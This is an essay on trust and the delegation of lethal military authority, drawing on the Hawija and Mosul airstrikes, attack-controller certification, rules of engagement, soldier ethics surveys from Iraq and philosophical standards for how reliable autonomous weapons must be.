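# Trust and the Delegation of Lethal Military Authority to People and Machines

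## What does it mean to delegate the power to kill, and what is trust in such a case?

A government that uses force gives officers, soldiers, pilots and, increasingly, machines some share in deciding whom and what to attack. Lethal authority is the recognised power to permit deadly attacks on particular people or targets. Delegation means giving a person or machine the authority to decide and act on one's behalf within stated limits, while remaining answerable for having given it. The giver is called the principal, and the recipient is called the agent.

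Armed forces have long had to judge which people should hold the power to kill. They now face the same question about weapons that pick their own targets and software that recommends targets to commanders. People disagree about the answer partly because "trust", "autonomy" and "authority" each have several meanings. An actual air strike helps to distinguish them.

### From parliament to cockpit

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the armed group Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside also exploded. The blast left a crater 11 metres deep, and people felt it 50 kilometres away, according to the rights group Ceasefire (2025). DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the blast destroyed hundreds of buildings in a residential area where people from other parts of Iraq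 had taken refuge. A Dutch commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, counted at least 70 dead civilians, and independent researchers confirmed at least 85.

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI, divides decisions about targets into three levels. Governments set a campaign's purpose and policy. Operational headquarters turn these into plans and allocate forces. Units then plan the missions in detail and carry them out. In Britain, a government directive defines who or what counts as a target and who may take which decisions, and ministers keep the decisions on some very sensitive targets for themselves. Rules of engagement, a commander's orders on when, where, against whom and how troops may use force, set further limits.

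In the Dutch case, parliament was at the top of the chain because it must approve all involvement in military missions (DutchNews, 2020). It could decide that Dutch aircraft would bomb Islamic State, but hardly which buildings they would hit, since the Dutch F-16s took part in some 2,100 raids.

That choice lay with the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, who selected and developed the targets and then passed them to other coalition members to strike, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). A Dutch officer at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, the "Red Card Holder", could veto any strike that fell outside Dutch rules. This officer knew that the damage might exceed the official estimate, according to a defence ministry investigation described by the monitoring group Airwars. But the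 Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the site, no means of verifying what the Americans told them, and no military lawyer there to advise the Red Card Holder. The independence of the veto is also in doubt, because the state's lawyers distanced themselves in court from the claim that a separate supervisor had checked the strike beforehand, NL Times reported.

What remained for the crews was execution, which meant getting the right bombs onto the right building at the right time.

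### Capability, permission and discretion

The capability to kill, permission to kill and discretion over whom to kill are easy to confuse. The Dutch crews had the capability, in their armed aircraft, and the permission, through a mandate from parliament and a target that others had approved, but they had almost no discretion. The Red Card Holder could stop a strike but could not choose one. The analysts who developed the target did more than anyone else to determine which building, and so which neighbourhood, would be hit, although they did not fly the aircraft or drop the bombs. Someone who asked only whether the pilots deserved to hold lethal force would therefore have overlooked the analysts.

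Discretion can also belong to one officer. On 17 March 2017, in Mosul, two Islamic State snipers fired on Iraqi soldiers from the second floor of a house. In *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, Isler (2017), the American general who led the inquiry, describes what followed. An Iraqi observer asked for a strike, and his battalion and brigade commanders approved the request. It went to a coalition strike cell in Erbil under a "Target Engagement Authority", the officer with the power to approve attacks. The cell's staff reviewed intelligence on the area and past reports of civilians there. The officer identified the snipers, judged that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, chose a 500-pound-class guided bomb with a delayed fuse and approved the strike.

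Tollast and colleagues call a target that emerges during operations "dynamic". Planners often have days or weeks to prepare for a "deliberate" target. When planners settle less beforehand, they leave more to whoever is on duty.

### What the law leaves to judgement

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, binds everyone in the chain. The lawyer Jessica Dorsey sets out its core duties in her chapter for Ceasefire. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions in attack* require attackers to do everything feasible to minimize expected civilian harm by verifying the target, choosing the least harmful means, staying able to call off the attack,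 and warning civilians unless circumstances rule it out.

The bomb in Mosul killed the two snipers and 105 civilians. More than a hundred people had taken shelter on the lower floors, and the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had stored upstairs. Isler, who investigated the strike for the coalition itself, nevertheless found it lawful. He reasoned that the snipers were a legitimate target, that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16–20% of the house, and that neither the coalition nor the Iraqis knew about the civilians. It is reasonable to ask whether the attackers had done everything feasible, given that Iraqi troops had watched the sector for three days without noticing a hundred people go into the house.

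The form of the reasoning is still sound. The law judges attackers by what they could reasonably have expected, not by how many people died. An officer with the power to approve attacks must therefore forecast civilian harm and military advantage and weigh one against the other, though the law doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage can justify. Distinction, or telling fighters from civilians, can take just as much judgement when fighters wear no uniform. In July 2002 the crew of an American gunship over Deh Rawud, in Afghanistan, saw fire from the ground, took it for an attack and fired on a wedding party.

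### When does a weapon become an agent?

Someone who fires a rifle delegates nothing to it. The shooter has settled who the target is, and the rifle supplies the force.

A soldier who lays a landmine gives up the decision about whom to kill without handing it to anyone else. The soldier does not know who will step on the mine, so whom it will kill is still undecided when the soldier leaves. Nothing assesses the victim after that, because the pressure plate reacts the same way to a child and an infantryman.

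With an ordinary homing missile, the shooter picks out the ship or aircraft, and the seeker keeps the missile on course towards it. Other weapons carry a description of their targets and apply it to objects that no operator has picked out. If a commander sends such a weapon to search a valley for armoured vehicles, the commander leaves open which vehicles it will attack, and the weapon's classification of its sensor data determines this.

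This suggests a working test for delegation. The principal leaves open a question that bears on who will die, and the agent settles it by assessing the case at hand. Delegation to machines is therefore a matter of degree, because it depends on how much a weapon's criteria leave to settle. If the criterion is "a radar transmitting on this frequency", the person who launches the missile has come close to picking the target, and the weapon is much like a mine with a better trigger. "A fighter taking part in hostilities" leaves a great deal to settle. People write the criteria in both cases, but soldiers also apply criteria that others wrote, so this does not rule out delegation.

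The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it is the 2012 definition with the word "human" removed before "operator". The department's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines. This scope fits the working test fairly well, though the directive probably excludes mines because they have treaties and policies of their own.

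A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides. American forces use one product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to host, manage and automate parts of their targeting work, according to Tollast and colleagues. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends seems to fall outside it. Yet at Hawija the people who selected and developed the target held most of the discretion. If software takes over that work, it may also take over much of the discretion, no matter who signs the approval. How much the signatory still decides depends on what he or she can check, and the Red Card Holder could check very little.

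### Reliance and trust

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. We are disappointed when something we merely rely on fails, whether it is a bridge, a tide table or another person's habit, but someone we trust can betray us. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been late, but he would not have betrayed them. On her account, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their ill will, or lack of goodwill, because we expect neither.

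Goodwill is an awkward basis for military trust, since a soldier can trust an officer who does not much care about him. Katherine Hawley's "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014) bases trust on commitment instead. On her account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. This fits armies well, since soldiers take oaths and follow orders. It also explains why nobody distrusts a jammed rifle, since rifles cannot make commitments. Reliance, then, is acting on the expectation that something will perform as predicted, without assuming anything about its motives. Trust is accepting vulnerability to an agent because one expects it to be both able and committed to do what it was given to do.

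Some writers do not separate trust from reliance. A widely used definition by Denise Rousseau and colleagues (1998), repeated in the British defence training card *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, refers to positive expectations about another's "intentions or behaviour". If expectations about behaviour are enough, as the "or" allows, one can trust a well-tested missile. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, another RUSI study, accept this for practical reasons. They acknowledge that some writers refuse to use the word "trust" where there is no motive or moral agency, but they apply it to artificial agents anyway and drop the assumption of a motive. "Trust" in this sense amounts to what Baier called reliance, while still sounding like something more. Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish two kinds of trust in weapons, one based on predictability and one on values.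 It is clearer to keep the two words and ask whether a given machine can earn trust or only reliance.

Trust also involves a truster, an agent and a task. One can sensibly trust a pilot to hit a building but not to choose which building to hit. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) makes the political complaint that, in British, American and Australian defence documents, talk of trustworthy systems pushes aside the question of whom the military will use them against, and for what purpose. That warning seems fair, because "trustworthy" means little until someone specifies the task, which in war includes the target.

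Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify it. Either can exist without the other. Just Security describes the coalition at Hawija as "entirely trust-based", and the Dutch could not find out whether the American intelligence was trustworthy.

The usual accounts of trust fit lethal authority badly in one respect, because in them the truster risks something of his or her own. When a government delegates lethal authority, the risk it accepts falls largely on other people. At Hawija, the people most exposed were the residents, who had not entrusted anything to anyone. An agent could therefore satisfy its principal in every way and still be unfit to hold the power.

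Trustworthiness is commonly divided into ability, benevolence and integrity, following a 1995 paper on organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, and integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. In a firm, benevolence towards the truster may be most of what one needs. In war, however, the truster is the commander, and benevolence towards a commander does not protect civilians. They have to rely on integrity, which protects them only if the principles are sound.

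### Engagement, campaign, war

The size of the decision matters too. The strike on the snipers in Mosul was a single engagement, a decision to attack one target on one occasion. It was also the sixth of 81 strikes the coalition carried out that day in support of the Iraqi advance.

A campaign consists of many engagements under common directions. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Tollast and colleagues, some reports counted nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, more than one a minute, and hundreds a day followed for five weeks. At that pace, senior commanders can approve target lists, rules and tolerable risks, but they can hardly approve each attack. An agent that chose the wrong target one time in a hundred would have made about nine wrong strikes in those 12 hours.

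A strategic decision settles whether to fight at all, or whether to use nuclear weapons. Examples include the decision to open the war against Iran and Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Such decisions are rare and unlike one another, so nobody can collect a record of similar cases, as one could for a bomb or a marksman. The duties of distinction and proportionality govern how to attack, so an agent that applied both perfectly would still not know whether to start a war.

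### What an agent might need

Five conditions might determine whether an agent is fit to hold lethal authority. *Competence* is the skill to do the task in the circumstances at hand. *Reliability* is doing it consistently, even in unrehearsed situations, which a brilliant marksman may fail to do. *Motive* means acting for the right reasons, or having something that serves the same function. *Obedience within the law* means carrying out lawful orders and refusing unlawful ones. *Accountability* means that someone answers for wrongful deaths, and it depends more on the institutions around the agent than on the agent itself.

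The five may not all be necessary. One could argue that if an agent is reliable enough, its motives don't matter to the people it spares. The natural reply is that evidence of reliability covers only the situations that someone has observed or tested, and that in other situations one has to count on the agent's good motives. Much of the disagreement about machines is over how strong that reply is.

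Accountability can fail even when every agent is human, because someone first has to find out who died. Ceasefire notes that in Afghanistan in 2010, American assessments based on aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. After the bombing of Hawija, the Dutch detachment commander filled in a report that asked about suspected civilian harm, and ticked "no" because he had seen no "hard evidence". Journalists took four years to prove whose aircraft had dropped the bombs.

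## How do armed forces decide that a person can be trusted with lethal force?

Armed forces cannot look into a soldier's mind, so they select, train and test people to ensure that the ones they authorize to use lethal force are more trustworthy. They also limit what each person may decide alone, which reduces how much trust is needed. The job of joint terminal attack controller is an especially good example of selection and testing, because NATO and the US Air Force publish detailed requirements for it.

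### Certifying a controller

A joint terminal attack controller works with troops on the ground and directs aircraft that attack targets near them. NATO's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2018) defines the controller's authority as directing the manoeuvres of attacking aircraft and clearing them to release their weapons. The ground commander decides what effect the attack should have, and the controller gives or withholds clearance. A mistake can kill civilians or the troops the controller is there to support.

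Selection works mostly by exclusion. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) bars people from serving as controllers if they are dependent on drugs or alcohol, lack a security clearance, fail the medical standards or have conscientious objector status. It also bars anyone whom the service has denied access to weapons or whom disciplinary action keeps from duty. Nuclear units screen their people more closely. Such rules remove people with known problems, but they don't show that everyone else has good judgement or sound motives.

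Candidates then take a course approved by their government. They must score at least 80% in written tests on subjects such as aircraft, munitions, weather and airspace, and they learn to choose weapons that limit collateral damage. After that they practise "controls", meaning attacks by real or simulated aircraft on a ground target, usually without dropping anything. NATO requires at least twelve successful controls, six of them with real aircraft. At least two must be at night, and at least one must use live or training munitions.

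The twelve must also cover three types of control, which differ in how closely the controller supervises the aircraft. In Type 1, the controller must see the aircraft and the target before clearing each attack. In Type 2, the controller still clears each attack separately but may be unable to see the aircraft, the target or both. In Type 3, the controller gives the aircrew some discretion by clearing them to make several attacks within one engagement, under stated restrictions.

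An instructor stands next to the trainee during every control, ready to take over. An evaluator then examines the trainee. Evaluators need at least a year's experience as instructors, and instructors need at least a year as qualified controllers.

Controllers must keep renewing their certification. To stay qualified under the NATO standard, a controller needs twelve successful controls in the past twelve months, again six with real aircraft, and no gap between controls longer than six months. The controller must also pass a new evaluation about every 18 months. A controller marked "unqualified" on any one task fails the whole evaluation. Under the American requirements, each six-month period must include an attack with real munitions. Those requirements also forbid anyone to direct aircraft within 12 hours of drinking alcohol.

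Armed forces trust each controller with particular tasks, and only while the controller stays in practice. Controllers who have not recently practised marking targets with a laser need supervision to do so, but they may still direct night attacks alone. Those who go more than 24 months without qualification lose their certification.

Twelve controls are a small sample, though. Someone who gets one control in ten wrong would still have a 28% chance of getting twelve in a row right. Evaluators accept this because they assume that a person who handles a dozen varied cases well has understood the task and will apply that understanding to new ones. The assumption is reasonable for people, since trainees resemble earlier trainees who went on to do the job, but the twelve controls do not establish it.

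The requirements also loosen during deployment. American controllers must be qualified and current when they deploy, without exception, but they then count as current until they return, and the U.S. Air Force waives the 18-month evaluation. NATO lets commanders make a similar allowance. These allowances are practical, since a war zone may have few evaluators and little opportunity for the full range of practice. But the formal checks lapse just when controllers start to face exhaustion, fear and the deaths of friends, which a training range can hardly reproduce.

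The rules on contractors show that a person needs both skill and the standing to exercise the state's power to kill. A former military controller who now works for a company may instruct trainees, and NATO even allows such people to serve as evaluators. But the US Air Force prohibits them from controlling strikes in combat, though they may be as competent as anyone in uniform, because contractors may not perform "inherently governmental functions".

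### Limiting what the agent may decide

Rules of engagement reduce the number of decisions an agent has to make, without changing the agent's abilities. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on residential compounds to a few prescribed circumstances. Before that, a young officer under fire from a house had more room to decide whether the danger justified bombing it. Under the new rules, McChrystal had already made much of that decision. The restriction meant that some troops might not get air support when they needed it, and McChrystal could not know from Kabul which troops those would be.

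Air defence units use a simpler system, the *weapons control status*, which ground forces have also adopted. It sets when a crew may fire at an aircraft. Under *weapons hold*, the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly, including those it cannot identify.

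A "weapons free" order does not necessarily show great confidence in the crew. A commander may give it because no friendly or civilian aircraft are in the area, so even a poor crew could do little harm. Armed forces often adjust how much discretion they give an agent to suit the surroundings, without having learned anything new about the agent. The law applies under every status, so a crew on "weapons free" may not attack civilians.

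For some targets, armed forces reserve the decision for someone more senior than the people on the spot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any planned strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved them all. Commanders may have dropped the strikes they could not defend before seeking approval, or the approval may have been a formality. Approval from above makes a senior person answerable, but it improves the decision only if that person knows or weighs something that the subordinate did not.

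A second check at the same level can be just as effective. According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, Australian gunners let a computer calculate their firing data, but someone must verify the result by hand against maps and safety traces before they fire. This reduces how far anyone has to trust the software or its operator, since a programming error won't affect the maps. The check works because it draws on separate information, which the Dutch officer with the veto at Hawija did not have.

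### Mission command and the problem of obedience

Limits have a drawback, because the person who sets them cannot foresee everything. Suppose a commander orders a company to occupy a hill to keep the enemy from crossing a river, and the enemy then crosses somewhere else. A company commander who knows only the order will hold the hill, but one who also knows its purpose can move to stop the crossing.

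*Mission command* is the doctrine that superiors should state the purpose and leave subordinates to choose the means. It goes back to the Prussian army of the 19th century, when battles had become too large and fast for one general to direct. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes NATO's definition, which combines "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution", but objects that this can be read too narrowly. Even the rigid Russian system leaves execution to subordinates, so to be different, mission command must delegate decisions as well. The American strategist John Boyd compared it to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to allow wide freedom over how to do so.

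The contract needs two things that rules cannot supply. The subordinate must understand the purpose as the superior does, including which means the superior would never accept. The superior must also have reason to trust the subordinate's judgement, and this comes mostly from having watched that person make decisions. An army can hardly start to develop such trust once the fighting has begun, which is why the military writer Donald Vandergriff, quoted in the same article, advises building mission command into training from the first days of basic training.

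Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, explains military obedience without assuming much confidence. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he applies principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study employers and employees, to civilian leaders and their armed forces. The military "works" when it does what the civilians would want if they could see everything it sees. It "shirks" when it pursues its own preferences. Besides laziness, shirking can include deliberate delay or exaggerating the cost of an operation to prevent it.

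Civilians know less about military matters than officers do, so they must decide how closely to monitor the officers. They can screen recruits, rely on journalists to report problems, send inspectors or take back a decision they had delegated. Feaver treats rules of engagement partly as a form of monitoring, because an officer who wants to exceed them must first report why. Closer monitoring catches more shirking but takes more effort, and officers take this into account.

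In simplified form, an officer shirks if *g* > *p* × *c*, where *g* is what the officer gains by disregarding the principal's wishes, *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, and *c* is how much the punishment would hurt the officer. A principal can therefore improve obedience by choosing officers who share its goals (lower *g*), watching them more closely (higher *p*) or punishing them more severely (higher *c*). The theory is about governments and generals, but the same reasoning applies to a captain and a platoon.

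Feaver's account explains why armed forces inspect, audit and court-martial people whom they also describe as honourable. Mission command does little to explain this, since its advocates mostly assume that superior and subordinate want the same thing. But the threat of punishment can hardly explain why soldiers advance under fire when nobody is watching and obedience may kill them. Feaver can reply that soldiers also care about honour and winning, which lowers *g*, but his theory takes those preferences as given, while mission command is largely a method for creating them. In the terms used earlier, Feaver shows how a principal can *rely* on an agent with doubtful motives, while mission command describes how a principal comes to *trust* an agent.

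The methods also hinder one another. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, Payne is sceptical of the complaint that satellite links let generals and politicians interfere in small tactical decisions, because senior people have too little attention to spare for much of that. He suspects that subordinates more often police themselves, avoiding the best course of action because someone might be watching. If he is right, monitoring makes officers cautious even when nobody has ordered them to be.

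Neither account covers much about the people force is used against. A perfectly obedient agent in Feaver's sense does what the principal wants, even if it is unlawful, and a subordinate can fully share a commander's criminal purpose. The duty to refuse unlawful orders therefore has to come from outside both accounts.

### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

In 2006 the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, a group of army researchers who studied the well-being of troops in Iraq, asked about battlefield ethics for the first time. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines anonymously between August and October. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants, which meant damaging or destroying property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was unnecessary.

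*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) presents the soldiers' answers alongside those of 2,195 soldiers the army surveyed in 2007.

| Soldiers' answers | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
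| Members of my unit "modify" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Members of my unit "ignore" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |
| Would report a comrade for violating the rules of engagement | 36% | 35% |

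The marines' attitudes were somewhat harsher. Human Rights First reported that 38% of them agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, compared with 47% of soldiers, and that 17% of each group thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. According to HuffPost, fewer than half of the marines would have reported a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian, compared with a little over half of the soldiers. HuffPost's figure for soldiers is higher than the 44% in the table.

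Officials told reporters that the researchers had chosen the units with the most combat, so the results do not describe all American troops in Iraq. People may also conceal their own misconduct, even in an anonymous survey. The questions about the soldiers' own conduct concerned insults, blows and property, so the survey did not measure how often troops killed unlawfully.

An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had lost friends were angry but did not act on their anger, and she credited their leaders and training. But about one in ten troops reported committing violence or needless destruction, whether out of anger or for some other reason.

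The answers about reporting seem to me more troubling for the controls described above. A commander rarely sees how a patrol behaves inside a house, and so depends on its members to report mistreatment. If only about a third of them would do so, *p* in Feaver's inequality is low. Comrades protect one another partly because they trust one another, and armies cultivate that trust because units fight badly without it.

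The soldiers who "modify" the rules of engagement are also hard to classify. Their comrades say they do it to accomplish the mission. Feaver would have to call this shirking, since it defies the principal's instructions. Yet it resembles mission command, in which subordinates put the purpose of a plan above its exact wording. A subordinate's strong commitment to the mission can make them more dangerous to civilians.

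Misconduct also rose with strain. Harben reports that troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat non-combatants. In a later study of a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical conduct best, and that post-traumatic stress disorder made no significant difference once they allowed for combat. If combat itself makes ordinary soldiers behave worse, the army cannot solve the problem just by removing a few damaged people. Someone who was trustworthy at the start of a tour may be less so by the end, which no entry test could have shown.

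Training seems to help. After the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the general commanding one of the divisions in Iraq ordered a new course. Officers and sergeants showed their subordinates short scenes from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, and discussed them for 60 to 90 minutes in all. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from the brigade who had answered the earlier survey with 421 surveyed about three months after the course. The share who admitted destroying property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreatment rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

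These effects are large, perhaps suspiciously large, for about an hour of discussion. The soldiers had recently heard from their own leaders which answers were right. Violence across Iraq was also falling at the time, and the study had no untrained group for comparison. Still, if even half the improvement was real, the soldiers' immediate superiors achieved it in very little time. After the course, though, about four in ten soldiers still would not commit to reporting a comrade.

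### A mistake by a well-prepared officer

People can also fail without being cruel or undisciplined. In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the mountains of Khowst in Afghanistan. Ramos (2026) recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, the Rangers had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken casualties, and smoke from burning ammunition was drifting up the ridge.

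Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

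No obvious step in selection or training would have prevented this. Ramos had experienced soldiers, air support and working radios, and he checked one report against another. But agreement between observers is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Three observers who each err one time in ten will then all be wrong together one time in a thousand, but if the same thing misleads them all, that may happen nearly one time in ten. At Khowst the intercepts may have led everyone to expect the enemy, and exhausted men who expect the enemy are likely to think they see him. Ramos doesn't offer this explanation, but it fits what he describes.

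Ramos concludes that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He still believes a human should keep the decision in close ground combat, because machines calculate and do not judge. His experience supports the first claim better than the second, since the judgement that failed was that of a skilled and conscientious person.

### The standard that people meet

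Armed forces don't expect people like Ramos to be infallible, and the law doesn't require it, so the coalition's inquiry could find the Mosul strike lawful. In practice, a person may hold lethal authority if they have passed a course, practised recently and stayed within the rules, and nothing known disqualifies them. Armed forces largely presume that the person's motives are good until there is evidence otherwise. They also assume that the person will remain fit through months of combat, though the surveys from Iraq give reason to doubt this.

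Most soldiers probably meet this standard most of the time, but the armed forces have been slow to find out how often soldiers attack the wrong people. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, a study for the US Joint Staff, noted that even after years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, no person or organisation in the Defense Department was responsible for assessing the problem comprehensively. A controller's file records every practice attack and the date and result of the last evaluation, but the certification requirements set no maximum rate of wrongful strikes in combat. Civilian deaths are so poorly counted that it would be hard to tell who had exceeded such a limit.

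## How reliable must the agent be, and how could anyone show it?

Armed forces authorise controllers without setting a rate of wrongful strikes that would disqualify them. They can hardly do the same for an autonomous weapon. Someone has to decide how often it may attack the wrong people, because engineers need a figure to design for and testers need one to judge whether the weapon has passed.

One possible standard is that the machine must do at least as well as the average soldier. A stricter one is that it must do at least as well as the best alternative the commander has. A regulator could instead put a fixed ceiling on the risk to civilians, however well or badly soldiers perform. The same machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary soldiers hit a civilian in 4 of every 100 attacks, a specially trained unit in 1, and a machine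 in 2. The machine meets the first standard, but it fails the second if the commander could send the trained unit instead. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would rule out the machine and both groups of soldiers.

### Better than the average soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known advocate of comparing machines with ordinary soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin (2010) is convinced that a robot could behave more ethically than soldiers do, though he does not expect it to be perfect. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels neither fear nor anger. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites the belief that scenario fulfilment contributed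 to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

His evidence about soldiers comes largely from the army's 2006 survey in Iraq. It found the misconduct described earlier, and 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. But the survey did not measure how often troops killed the wrong people, so it does not provide a human error rate to compare with a machine's.

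Most of Arkin's reasons concern causes of human error that a machine would lack. Removing those causes helps civilians only if the machine doesn't add as many errors of its own, and Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants as an unsolved problem. Rage also had little to do with the deaths at Hawija and Mosul, where the attackers misjudged what a bomb would set off or did not know who was inside. A machine with the same information could have made the same mistakes. Better sensors might have found the people sheltering in Mosul, so Arkin's argument about sensors seems stronger to me than his argument about emotions.

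Arkin is also more cautious than his thesis suggests. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he expects machines to outperform soldiers mainly in narrow, well-defined situations, and "not soon and not easily". He had tested his own prototype only in simulation, and he supported a moratorium until such weapons met international standards.

The philosopher Erich Riesen sets a lower standard in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). He argues that an autonomous weapon is good enough if it follows the laws of war as well as the average system under human control, such as a drone. It would then spare soldiers death, trauma and guilt without making civilians worse off. But under this standard, the side that uses the weapon may get all the benefit, while civilians face a different risk of the same size.

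The best-alternative standard has some support in law, which requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller infers that if an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than soldiers would, a state that has one must use it. By the same reasoning, a state could not defend using the machine by showing that it harms fewer civilians than the average soldier would, if a better-trained unit or a day's delay would harm fewer still.

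### A fair share of the risk

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, offer the most careful account of how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. They respond to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that using such a weapon is wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for its war crimes.

They start from the premise that these weapons are engineered systems, like bridges and medicines. Every such system has a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability it should reach. Setting that level means weighing the system's value and cost against the harm its failures will do, and considering who will suffer it.

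Their next premise is that nobody is to blame for a failure if the system was as reliable as it ought to be and everyone did their job. For example, a flood of a size expected once in 300 years may sweep away a properly built bridge. If a standard allows a medicine to cause hallucinations in up to 1 patient in 1,000, one case cannot show whether the medicine meets it; that requires the records of many patients. Likewise, if a standard allows a weapon to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, a single civilian death does not prove that the weapon was faulty or that anyone was to blame.

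We cannot say who is to blame for a death without knowing how much risk the attackers were allowed to impose. If a weapon is morally required never to err, someone is to blame for every civilian it kills, but if some errors are permissible, some deaths are nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller therefore hold that the fair distribution of risk matters more than responsibility.

They then state the case for demanding zero errors, which is that the civilians have not consented to the new risk and the attacker's soldiers escape danger at the civilians' expense. Simpson and Müller make this complaint precise by comparing ways to protect 20 million people. The first two interventions in the table come from the philosopher James Lenman.

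| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal cut | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Larger equal cut | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

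Sacrificing a minority kills fewer people than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would have been if nobody had acted. Lenman concludes that those who impose a risk must do more than reduce total deaths; they must take precautions that they could justify to each person exposed to it. The critic says autonomous weapons fail this test because they make one country's soldiers safe by endangering another country's civilians.

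Simpson and Müller reply that the critic should compare robots with human soldiers, not with peace, because without robots the enemy would send people. If a force that includes autonomous weapons poses less risk of unjust death to civilians than an all-human force, the civilians gain too, just as villagers gain from a dam that might burst but is less likely to drown them than the river was. The civilians still gain less than the soldiers, whose risk disappears. It would be fairer to cut both groups' risk by the same large amount, but that isn't possible, because the machines cannot take the civilians out of danger altogether.

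They end by requiring that the risk to civilians be lower than an all-human force would impose and as low as technology allows. They do not claim that meeting both conditions would justify using the weapons, since safer wars might, for instance, become more common.

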